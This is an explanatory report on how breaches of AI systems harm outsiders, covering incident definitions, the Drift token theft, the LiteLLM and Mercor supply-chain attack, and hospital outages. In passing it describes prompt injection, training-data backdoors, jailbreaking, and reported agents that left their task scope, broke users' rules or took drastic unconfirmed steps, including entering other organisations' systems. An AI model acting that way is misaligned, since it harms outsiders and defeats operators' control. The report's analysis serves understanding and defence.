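# How breaches of AI systems harm outsiders, damage trust, and who pays

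## What counts as a breach of an AI system, and whom it can harm

Companies, hospitals and public offices give artificial intelligence (AI) systems a great deal of information about other people, and more and more work to do with it. When the security of such a system fails, the harm can extend beyond its owner and users. Suppose intruders get into an AI service that a firm sells for answering customers' emails. A travel agency has connected the service to its booking records, so the intruders also copy its clients' passport numbers and home addresses. Fraudsters then borrow money in the clients' names, and lenders and police forces that have never dealt with the agency or the AI firm bear part of the cost.

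A breach of an AI system is a security failure in which someone gets into, alters or disables the system, or in which the system itself acts beyond the limits its owners set. The term overlaps with "attack", which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) defines, following an international security standard, as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal something of value, or to gain access to it or use it without authority. Such an attempt can fail without causing a breach, and a breach can also occur without an attacker.

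### Four kinds of breach

Security engineers have long sorted failures by whether the owner loses confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should) or availability (it works when people need it). The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on AI in much the same way but uses the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

A breach may leak secrets, including the records used to train a model, the files a customer lets it read, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An attacker does not always have to break into a computer to get secrets. NIST describes attacks in which someone asks a model ordinary questions and studies the answers to recover pieces of the training data, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in it. If the records came from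 a clinic, the second attack alone can do harm by revealing that the person was a patient there.

An attacker may instead change how the system behaves. One way is to plant examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. Another, called indirect prompt injection, is to hide instructions in a web page or document that the system may read. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that removing a flaw may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, and may not be feasible at all. They therefore expected some owners to keep systems online despite known flaws.

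Attackers can stop an AI service by overloading the model with requests that take a lot of computation to answer, or make it useless by corrupting its training data. Everyone who relies on the service then has to do without it.

The system may also act beyond its limits. This mostly happens with AI agents, which take actions on computers, such as running code or using accounts, instead of only answering questions. When an agent reaches computers or data that its operators meant to keep it from, the breach is a containment failure. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites sources showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute were all the subject of incident reports in 2026. Several of those reports were about agents that got into other organisations' systems.

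*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. In 72 of the incidents analysed, an agent did harm in real use rather than in a researcher's demonstration or a developer's test. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and 10 were containment breaches.

At least 17 of the 72 incidents plainly count as breaches. Wang and colleagues classed 10 as cases where the agent left the scope of its task and 7 as cases where it broke an explicit rule from its user. They attributed another 23 to a wrong target, as when an agent deletes live records instead of test ones, and 21 to unchecked authority, meaning a drastic step for which a human procedure would have required confirmation. An agent that wipes the wrong database with permissions it legitimately holds has made a serious error, but it has crossed a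 limit only if someone had set one. The figure of 62 is therefore not a count of agents exceeding their limits. The numbers are also somewhat uncertain because AI models assigned the causes. When another model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed on the cause in 55.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering harm that an adversary intends. By that definition, an agent that leaves its test environment without anyone intending it to would be a safety problem rather than a security one. The distinction is useful to engineers choosing tools, because a method that detects accidental errors in a message will not stop deliberate forgery. It is much less useful for counting victims, because a company whose computers an outside agent has entered has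 suffered an intrusion, whatever the agent's operator intended.

Leaving out such cases would also hide a change in who gets hurt. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that ordinary security reporting rests on the assumption that a malicious outsider exploits a system and harms its operator. But when an agent breaks into somebody else's network, the agent's operator may lose very little.

### Breach without harm, and harm without breach

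A breach is a separate event from the harm it causes, and official definitions are mostly based on the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An injury caused by a faulty medical chatbot therefore counts even if there was no security failure.

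Several reporting rules do not cover a breach that has caused no harm. California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models requires their large developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical wording, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the European Union, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on harm, so Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that it does not cover a compromised agent until the compromise hurts someone. Other definitions include harm that might have happened, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the disagreement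 as unresolved. Comparing counts of "AI incidents" therefore requires knowing which sort of definition each count uses.

### Misuse of a working system

A breach also differs from misuse. If a swindler asks a writing assistant for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice and sends it to a thousand strangers, the assistant has worked as its developer intended. Nobody broke into the system, and there is no flaw to repair. Better security around the model would not have protected the victims.

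Misuse is harder to distinguish from a breach when the developer has tried to prevent it. Many models refuse requests for malicious software, for example, and people look for wording that gets round the refusal, a practice known as jailbreaking. NIST puts such attacks in a separate category, "misuse enablement", in which someone deliberately gets round the owner's technical restrictions on the system. The attacker may be a paying customer with a valid password. Lin and colleagues also say that much misuse involves both unintended flaws and deliberate exploitation.

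A workable test is whether somebody had to defeat a restriction. Under that test, the swindler's letter is misuse and a successful jailbreak is a breach, because the jailbreak changes the system's behaviour against the owner's rules. Some cases remain unclear. Musser and colleagues found deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in AI. They give the example of a person wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera, which degrades the system's performance but is also normal behaviour on a sunny day. Refusals can also be hard to classify. A model may refuse one phrasing of a question and answer another, and it can be hard to tell whether the person who got an answer defeated a restriction or asked more clearly.

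### The parties, and what external harm means

Five parties recur in these events. The developer builds the AI model or system. The deployer puts it to use, often after buying it from someone else. Users work with it or receive its answers. Bystanders have no dealings with it, though it may hold data about them or act on computers they depend on. The attacker, if there is one, tries to break into the system or make it serve another purpose. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, but NIST notes that with modern language models, different organisations commonly collect the data, train the model and build the application. The public AI Incident Database, which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes, has separate fields for the organisation that operated the system and the parties it harmed or nearly harmed.

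An outsider is anyone harmed by a breach who neither built nor ran the breached system. Who counts as an outsider therefore depends on which system was breached. If intruders break into an AI firm's computers, a travel agency that uses the firm's AI is an outsider, and so are the agency's clients. If the agency runs an AI assistant itself and leaves it accessible to anyone, the agency is the deployer, and only people outside the agency, such as its clients, are outsiders.

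External harm, which economists call an externality, is the part of the outsiders' loss that the system's owner does not have to pay for. For example, a leaking washing machine ruins the ceiling of the flat below, and the repair costs $3,000. If the machine's owner pays $1,000 of that, the external harm is $2,000. If the owner pays the whole bill, there is no external harm, although the damage is the same. External harm therefore depends on who pays as well as on the amount of damage, and an owner who expects to pay only part of the bill has less reason to replace an old hose before it leaks.

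### The AI Security Map

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to connect problems inside AI systems with harm to people. The researchers, who work at KDDI Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications group KDDI, found that earlier surveys mostly catalogued attacks and defences or dealt with one concern at a time, such as privacy. Those surveys seldom followed an attack through to the people it affects. KDDI also offers the map on a public website, which opened in March 2025 (KDDI, *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM*, 2025).

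The map has two halves. The "information system aspect" covers nine properties that an AI system should have: confidentiality, integrity, availability, explainability, fairness of output, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. The "external influence aspect" covers effects on people and society, under headings such as privacy, disinformation, medical care and critical infrastructure. Kato and colleagues list 36 harms in this second half and divide them among four groups.

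| Group | Whom it covers | Harms listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People and organisations that use AI | 12 | Lost job opportunities because of biased output |
| Non-consumers | People and organisations that do not | 13 | A model leaks their personal information |
| Society | Groups of many people and organisations | 9 | Damage to critical infrastructure |
| AI system providers | Those who supply systems that use AI | 2 | Loss of reputation |

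These groups are broader than the five parties above. A bank that deploys a chatbot and a customer who types a question into it are both "consumers". Kato and colleagues concede that the categories need splitting, but the table still shows that only the harms in the bottom row are certain to affect the company that supplied the system.

Damage passes from the inner half of the map to the outer half in two ways. In a direct chain, a single failure causes the harm, as when a loss of confidentiality violates the privacy of the people in the data, many of whom may never have used the system. An indirect chain has several links. Kato and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to damage a language model's integrity. The administrators then lose control of what the model produces, and the attacker can make it write false stories. The stories spread, and people who have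 never used the model make decisions based on them. Integrity has the most such connections in the map, since its loss can undermine all six properties beyond the traditional three.

Some of the harms can occur without a breach. Software that writes good code quickly is useful to criminals because it is accurate and available, so a cyberattack can begin with an AI system whose security is intact.

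The map classifies harms but does not measure them. Kato and colleagues sorted the entries by hand from papers and guidelines, and they leave the size of each impact to future work. The map has 13 entries for non-consumers and 12 for consumers, but these counts do not show which group suffers more, or how often.

The map also does not yet cover agents. Kato and colleagues define controllability as a state in which administrators control the AI and it "does not run amok or affect other environments", so losing controllability describes a containment failure fairly well. But every cause they list for that loss is some form of attack. The map therefore has a heading for an agent that exceeds its limits without being attacked, but lists no cause that would explain it.

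### Why an AI breach can reach further than an ordinary one

Breaches of ordinary software also spread between firms, but three features of AI can widen a breach's reach. Agents act directly on operating systems and connected services, as Pustozerova and colleagues stress, so an agent with broad access can do damage in every account and machine it can reach, whether an attacker controls it or it errs on its own. Many firms build their products on the same few models, and NIST warns that a weakness in one such model can affect a wide range of applications and their users. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

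## How a breach at one AI supplier reaches its customers and their customers

A company that buys an AI product usually has to connect it to other systems. A sales team's chat agent needs the customer records, and a program that sends questions to a language model needs a key to the model developer's service. The supplier then has access to many other firms' systems, or writes code that runs inside them. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker targets a supplier or a shared component to reach everyone who relies on it. Investigators and victims have published enough about two such attacks, in August 2025 and March 2026, to trace the harm from one organisation to the next.

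### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that helps companies find and respond to likely buyers. Its supplier, Salesloft, let customers link it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests.

Such a link works through an access token, a digital key that lets one service act inside a customer's account on another. An administrator at the customer firm signs in to Salesforce once and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues a token, which Drift sends with each request. The customer never has to give Drift its password and can cancel the token at any time. But Salesforce accepts the token from whoever presents it, so a thief with a copy can do whatever the customer allowed Drift to do.

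The intrusion began at Salesloft, months before any customer lost data. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant found that someone had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's cloud account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' connections. Salesloft published these findings without explaining how the intruder had entered the GitHub account, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted.

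*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the theft, which ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts, where they first counted the client companies, possible sales, users and support requests. Then they exported the records in bulk. One query fetched the names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers of recently active users, and another fetched up to 10,000 support requests. The thieves deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained, so victims could still look for traces of the theft.

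Adding another victim took the thieves very little effort. The Google analyst Tyler McLellan explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. A program then repeated the same export for each target. The thieves did not have to guess a password or find a flaw at any customer firm.

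Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys, though the stolen contact details would also help a fraudster sound convincing. A Salesforce token gives access only to Salesforce, but people who want help with a fault sometimes paste login details for other systems into a support request. The thieves searched the stolen text for keys to AWS, where many firms run their own computers and databases, and for credentials to Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing data. They could do this with an ordinary text search, because the identifiers of long-lasting AWS keys begin with the same four letters. A key in a support request may also belong to the client who sent the request, in which case the next victim is a company that may never have used Drift.

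Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed the product from its app store. That stopped the attacks but left customers with a lot of work. Larsen and colleagues advised each customer to treat its data as compromised, review every service it had connected to Drift, check the logs, search its Salesforce records for passwords and keys, and replace any it found. Customers had to open a support case with Salesforce to learn exactly which queries the thieves had run. Firms had to check even if the thieves had found nothing useful, because nobody could know that in advance.

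Salesloft also gave some customers wrong information at first, indicating that the theft did not affect those who had not linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators told every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised. A customer that had connected Drift only to its email therefore learned of the danger nearly three weeks after the thieves used those tokens. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft was restored on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

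The number of victims is uncertain. Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce said the theft had affected a small number of its customers. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. Many of the 700 may have lost nothing important, and a company that lost data may not announce it, so 22 is best read as a minimum and 700 as a rough measure of how many firms had to investigate.

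Cyber Daily named Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and the security company Zscaler among the firms that the thieves reached through Drift. Both look after parts of other companies' networks, so their clients' support requests can contain details of the clients' own systems. It is not certain that the thieves reached those systems. When Google published its findings in late August 2025, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating. But that was only about a week after the thefts ended, and the credentials would work until someone replaced them.

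### The poisoned LiteLLM library

The Drift thieves stole permissions that customers had given to a supplier. In the LiteLLM attack, the victims' own computers downloaded and ran the malicious code.

LiteLLM is an open-source code library that programmers build into their software to connect it to AI services from different developers. Programmers download it 97 million times a month, and it is in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

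The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got in through one of LiteLLM's own suppliers. They had earlier planted malicious code in Trivy, a widely used tool that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, describes three weaknesses that allowed the damage. First, the pipeline did not "pin" Trivy to a particular, known version, so it ran the poisoned one. Second, every step in the pipeline shared the same environment, so Trivy could read material meant for other steps. Third, that material included long-lasting passwords for publishing new releases.

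The attackers used those passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python libraries. The first went up at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. The Next Web dates the upload to 27 March and reports that one of the later lawsuits does too. LiteLLM's own record, which supports 24 March, is better evidence and fits the dates that Mercor, a victim of the attack, later gave for the intrusion into its systems.

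A 40-minute attack can reach victims because many firms' systems automatically rebuild their software and fetch the newest version of each library. LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, which averages about 2,200 a minute, or roughly 90,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims must be much smaller, because some of those downloads would have been older, pinned versions and a single firm can account for thousands.

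Some of the people at risk had never chosen to use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that other software, such as a toolkit for building AI agents, could have installed the library as a component. The breach did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official packaged version, which used fixed versions of its components.

The malicious code searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, encrypted what it found, and sent it to an internet address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. One of the two versions ran whenever the computer started any Python program, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM told affected users to assume every credential on the machine was compromised and replace it. It also told them to look for a file the malware left behind and check their records for other machines that had installed either version.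 A consultancy that kept a client's database password on such a machine would have had to ask the client to change it too.

Estimates of the total damage are poorly supported. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI system wrote that summary, and the source of its numbers is unclear. The pipeline figure is also nearly five times the roughly 90,000 downloads expected in 40 minutes, so it may include pipelines that use LiteLLM but never received the malware. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, which is consistent with the OECD's count of organisations but does not independently confirm it.

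LiteLLM replaced its keys, rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments, and began signing its releases cryptographically so that users could check where they came from. On 21 October 2026 it published malware again, in version 1.107.0. An attacker had got past several independent controls, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release. This version stole credentials and also loaded tools for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Because a signature shows which pipeline produced a release, it offers no protection once an attacker controls that pipeline, and it may even reassure users who check it.

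### From LiteLLM to Mercor, and from Mercor to its contractors

Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor was an outsider to the breach of LiteLLM, but the attack spread into Mercor's own systems, which made its contractors and customers outsiders to a second breach.

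In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told contractors that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder had downloaded data. The poisoned library was available for 40 minutes, but it gave the intruder access to Mercor's systems for up to a week. Mercor had first emailed its contractors in early April about an incident, but those affected did not learn until late June which of their details the intruder had taken.

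No primary source confirms how much data the attackers took. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed as much as four terabytes, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), but The Record reported the gang's claim as hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web, citing the hackers and court filings, breaks the larger figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The court filings add little, because at least one complaint cites public reporting for the same three amounts, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld. The gang published samples that apparently included internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It probably had some real data, but the four-terabyte figure is still only the attackers'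 claim.

On 1 April, Lisa Gill filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, alleging that poor security at Mercor had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The data may include full names and Social Security numbers, which American lenders use to check who is applying for credit. Mercor (2026) replied in June, without giving a number, that the breach had affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both descriptions can be right, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million. Mercor also said that it had no evidence of anyone using the data for fraud, and that the breach had not affected its employees' data.

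Mercor's customers had a different worry because the company sees how competing AI developers choose and label their training data. In April, The Next Web, drawing on reporting by the magazine *Wired*, wrote that the thieves might have taken details of those methods. Mercor maintains that the breach had very limited impact on customers' information because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. According to The Next Web, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and did not comment publicly.

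That decision also hurt contractors on Meta's projects. They reportedly could not log hours during the pause, and nobody could tell them when work would resume, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Staff in at least one project channel heard only that Meta was reassessing the scope of the work. Contractors could lose income even if the intruder had never accessed their files. The effects spread from Trivy to LiteLLM, then to Mercor, to Meta and back to Mercor's workers, most of whom had no reason to have heard of Trivy or LiteLLM.

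Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor wrote on 25 June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta among the "frontier labs", the developers of the most capable models, or if Meta made its decision after that date. In either case, Mercor lost one large customer because of the breach, while the others, by its own account, gave it more work.

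### How the number of victims grows

In both attacks, each organisation accepted something from the one before it without checking again. Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens because the customers had approved them, perhaps long before. LiteLLM ran whatever version of Trivy its pipeline fetched. Mercor's systems ran the new version of LiteLLM, and Mercor's contractors had handed over identity documents because the job required them. Each decision was ordinary on its own, and nobody making one could see the whole chain.

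The number of people exposed depends on how many customers each supplier has and on whether the stolen material contains keys to the next organisation. A small calculation shows how these two factors combine, using the lower and upper figures for the Drift theft, 22 and 700 firms. The other numbers are invented: each firm keeps records on 200 client companies, one client in 100 has sent the firm a key that still works, and each client company holds data on 1,000 people.

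| Who is exposed | If 22 firms lost data | If 700 firms lost data |
|---|---|---|
| Client companies named in the stolen records | 4,400 | 140,000 |
| Client companies whose working keys are in the records | 44 | 1,400 |
| People whose data those keys could open | 44,000 | 1,400,000 |

The totals are too high if the firms share clients, because the calculation then counts some companies twice. The last row gives the number of people at risk, who are harmed only if a thief uses the keys. That number falls to zero if the records contain no working keys, so a firm that keeps passwords out of its support requests also protects people it doesn't deal with directly. The two figures for the first link, 22 and 700, differ by a factor of about 32, so every later figure is uncertain by the same factor.

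Cleanup work also grows with the number of affected customers, even if the thieves never use the keys they stole. If each firm needs 40 hours to search its records and replace its credentials, 700 firms need 28,000 hours, about what 16 people work in a year. Any part of the cost of this work that Salesloft does not reimburse is external harm.

A breach can also stop before it reaches customers further down the supply chain. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM said the Mistral package posed no danger to its users because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package.

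Supply-chain attacks predate current AI products. Nolan recalls the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, in which a criminal gang breached hundreds of organisations and affected nearly 100 million people. Cory Michal, security chief at the software company AppOmni, told CyberScoop that connections between cloud services had long been a known blind spot at most companies. Neither the Drift thieves nor TeamPCP had to trick an AI model, and ordinary security measures, such as tokens that expire quickly, apply to both cases. AI products add to the danger mainly by adding connections. A sales chatbot is more useful when it can read customer records, and a library that links programs to many AI services tends to be installed on machines that store the keys to those services.

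### What the suppliers have offered, and who has sued them

Mercor has offered the affected contractors 24 months of free credit monitoring and help with restoring a stolen identity, but they had to enrol by 1 October 2026 with the code in its letter. The monitoring alerts people to changes in their credit file. It does not stop a fraudster from applying for a loan, and a thief can keep a Social Security number for much longer than 24 months. It also does nothing for contractors who lost paid hours. Mercor suggested that people watch their bank statements and told them how to freeze their credit files, which is free and prevents most new borrowing in their name until they lift the freeze.

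HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions against Mercor in the federal court for Northern California in April, all from independent contractors. Besides claims about the theft, plaintiffs in some suits accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors, sharing their data with clients, and using recordings of their interviews to train AI without properly telling them, according to Teiss. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative, and says it complies with the law.

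One suit also names companies further up the supply chain. In Texas, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran have sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker Berrie AI, and the compliance firm Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. LiteLLM's public response to its users has consisted of technical help: safe versions, scripts for finding infected machines, and instructions for replacing keys.

After the Drift theft, Salesloft notified the affected customers and hired Mandiant to investigate. Salesforce has insisted that the problem lay in the app's connection, not in a flaw in its own platform, but it is still being sued over stolen customer data. In January 2026, a federal judge in Northern California combined 13 class actions against Salesforce over a 2025 breach, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). The plaintiffs allege negligent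 data security, though it is unclear how many of the 13 cases concern Drift.

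## What happens to the public when a service it depends on fails

In the Drift and Mercor breaches, intruders harmed people by taking data about them. A failed system can also harm people whose data it doesn't hold. When hospitals, airlines, banks or benefits offices rely on a system that fails, their work stops or goes wrong, and patients, passengers and claimants bear much of the loss.

The deaths and losses measured below come from ransomware attacks on hospitals and a faulty software update in July 2024. No AI system failed in these incidents, but they are still useful evidence because a patient whose scan comes late is in the same danger whichever kind of software failed.

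### A system that stops and a system that gives wrong answers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to sort 500 head scans a day so that doctors see possible brain bleeds first. Attackers flood the service with requests and it stops. Staff notice within minutes and go back to reading scans in the order they arrive. Some urgent patients wait longer, but the hospital knows which day's scans the failure affected.

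Suppose instead that the attackers have tampered with the model's training data, so that the model puts one scan in 100 in the wrong place in the queue. The screen looks normal, and if nobody notices for 60 days, the model will have sorted 30,000 scans and misplaced 300 of them. The hospital doesn't know which 300, so it has to check all 30,000. AI makes such tampering harder to spot, because even an intact model makes some mistakes and a few more may not stand out.

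A stoppage also has a known date, so researchers can compare patients before and after it. This is partly why the good studies are about stoppages, and why the small number of recorded tampering cases is poor evidence that tampering is rare.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

Ransomware locks an organisation out of its own computers until it pays. The best estimate of its effect on patients is in *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matches a list of attacks on American hospitals with claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) reports 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

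The researchers compared death rates between patients who were already in hospital when an attack began and patients who had gone home earlier. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so their death rate would probably be higher even without an attack. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack. The remaining difference should be the effect of the attack. They used two sets of comparison hospitals: similar ones elsewhere in the same state, and ones that were attacked at least five weeks later.

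| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate in the sample | Rise during an attack (95% range) | Rise without the two largest attacks (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points (0.4 to 2.1) | 1.15 points (0.0 to 2.3) |
| Attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 points (0.5 to 2.3) | 1.26 points (0.1 to 2.4) |

The ranges follow from the standard errors Neprash and colleagues report. A rise of 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points means about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients, or 34% to 38% more than usual. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting total at 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, about one a month. This total excludes younger patients and anyone else outside traditional Medicare.

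Attacks probably increase deaths, but by how much is uncertain. The draft estimated a rise of only 0.77 points compared with the same-state hospitals, which was just short of statistical significance by the usual test. It also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during attacks may therefore have died within weeks anyway, though the 30-day figure could also be too noisy to show a real increase.

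According to the draft, income from scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, so doctors probably treated many patients without images they would normally have had. Deaths rose more in attacks that forced hospitals to turn ambulances away or delay care, and more among Black patients, at about 2.2 percentage points. McGlave and colleagues estimate that the average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of a year's total, which doesn't include the loss to patients who died.

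Short attacks may do much less harm. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals, but no difference in deaths from the baseline. The attack lasted less than 24 hours and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected. But this was a side result and covers the whole year, so it may reflect other problems at hospitals with old computers.

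Investigators can sometimes link an attack to a particular death. Straw and colleagues cite reports that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for London hospitals, caused 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. The harm came from cancelled transfusions and operations. Their review covers 59 studies but does not combine the results into one estimate, because some studies count cancelled appointments, some measure survival and others record what staff saw.

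### What happens at the hospital next door

Patients turned away from one hospital go to another. In May 2021, ransomware disabled a four-hospital group in San Diego for a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby hospitals that belonged to a different organisation. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, the typical wait for a treatment room grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a clinician increased from 158 to 360. Confirmed stroke cases rose from 22 to 47, but staff scanned stroke patients as quickly as before.

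Cardiac arrest patients fared worse. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At the same two hospitals, 4 out of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, 1 out of 22 during it, and 5 out of 12 afterwards. A few different outcomes would change these rates a great deal, and the researchers lacked complete records of how long the ambulances took. Across the country, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began. Both results can be true, because a crowded emergency department is most dangerous to people who arrive needing help within minutes.

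According to McGlave and colleagues, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that hospitals hit by cyberattacks could not treat. The nearby hospitals' spare capacity probably saved lives, but it is available only while their own systems work.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells software that watches other companies' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update with a programming error, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. Staff had to repair each machine by hand. There was no attacker, so this was not a breach, but it shows how one supplier's mistake can stop many organisations on the same day.

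*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already checking over the internet whether hospitals' systems were responding when the outage began. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Where the researchers could time the recovery by scanning hospitals' network addresses, 58% were back within six hours and 8% took more than two days. The study did not measure harm to patients, and some hospitals may have had ways to keep working that the researchers could not see from outside.

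Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the most widely quoted figure for direct losses at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Estimated losses were $1.94 billion for health care companies, $1.15 billion for banks, about $860 million for six airlines, and only $36 million for 130 manufacturers. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published the figures five days after this one, so the total is a rough estimate from a model. It also leaves out losses to smaller companies, passengers and patients.

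Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which also models such risks, put losses for the whole cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Insured companies could still face disputes. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), the airline says that seven insurers paid its claim and Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share. CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The credits equaled about 1% of Parametrix's total, and customers could spend them only with CrowdStrike.

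### Delta's claim and its passengers' claims

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, far more than any other American airline, and puts its loss at about $500 million. That is more than half of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines, so either the estimate was too low or Delta's slow recovery was unusually expensive. CrowdStrike blames the slow recovery on Delta's old computer systems and says the airline ignored offers of help. Delta says CrowdStrike released the update with almost no testing and sent it to every customer at once rather than to a few first. The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into Delta's recovery (Fortune, 2024) and closed it in June 2026.

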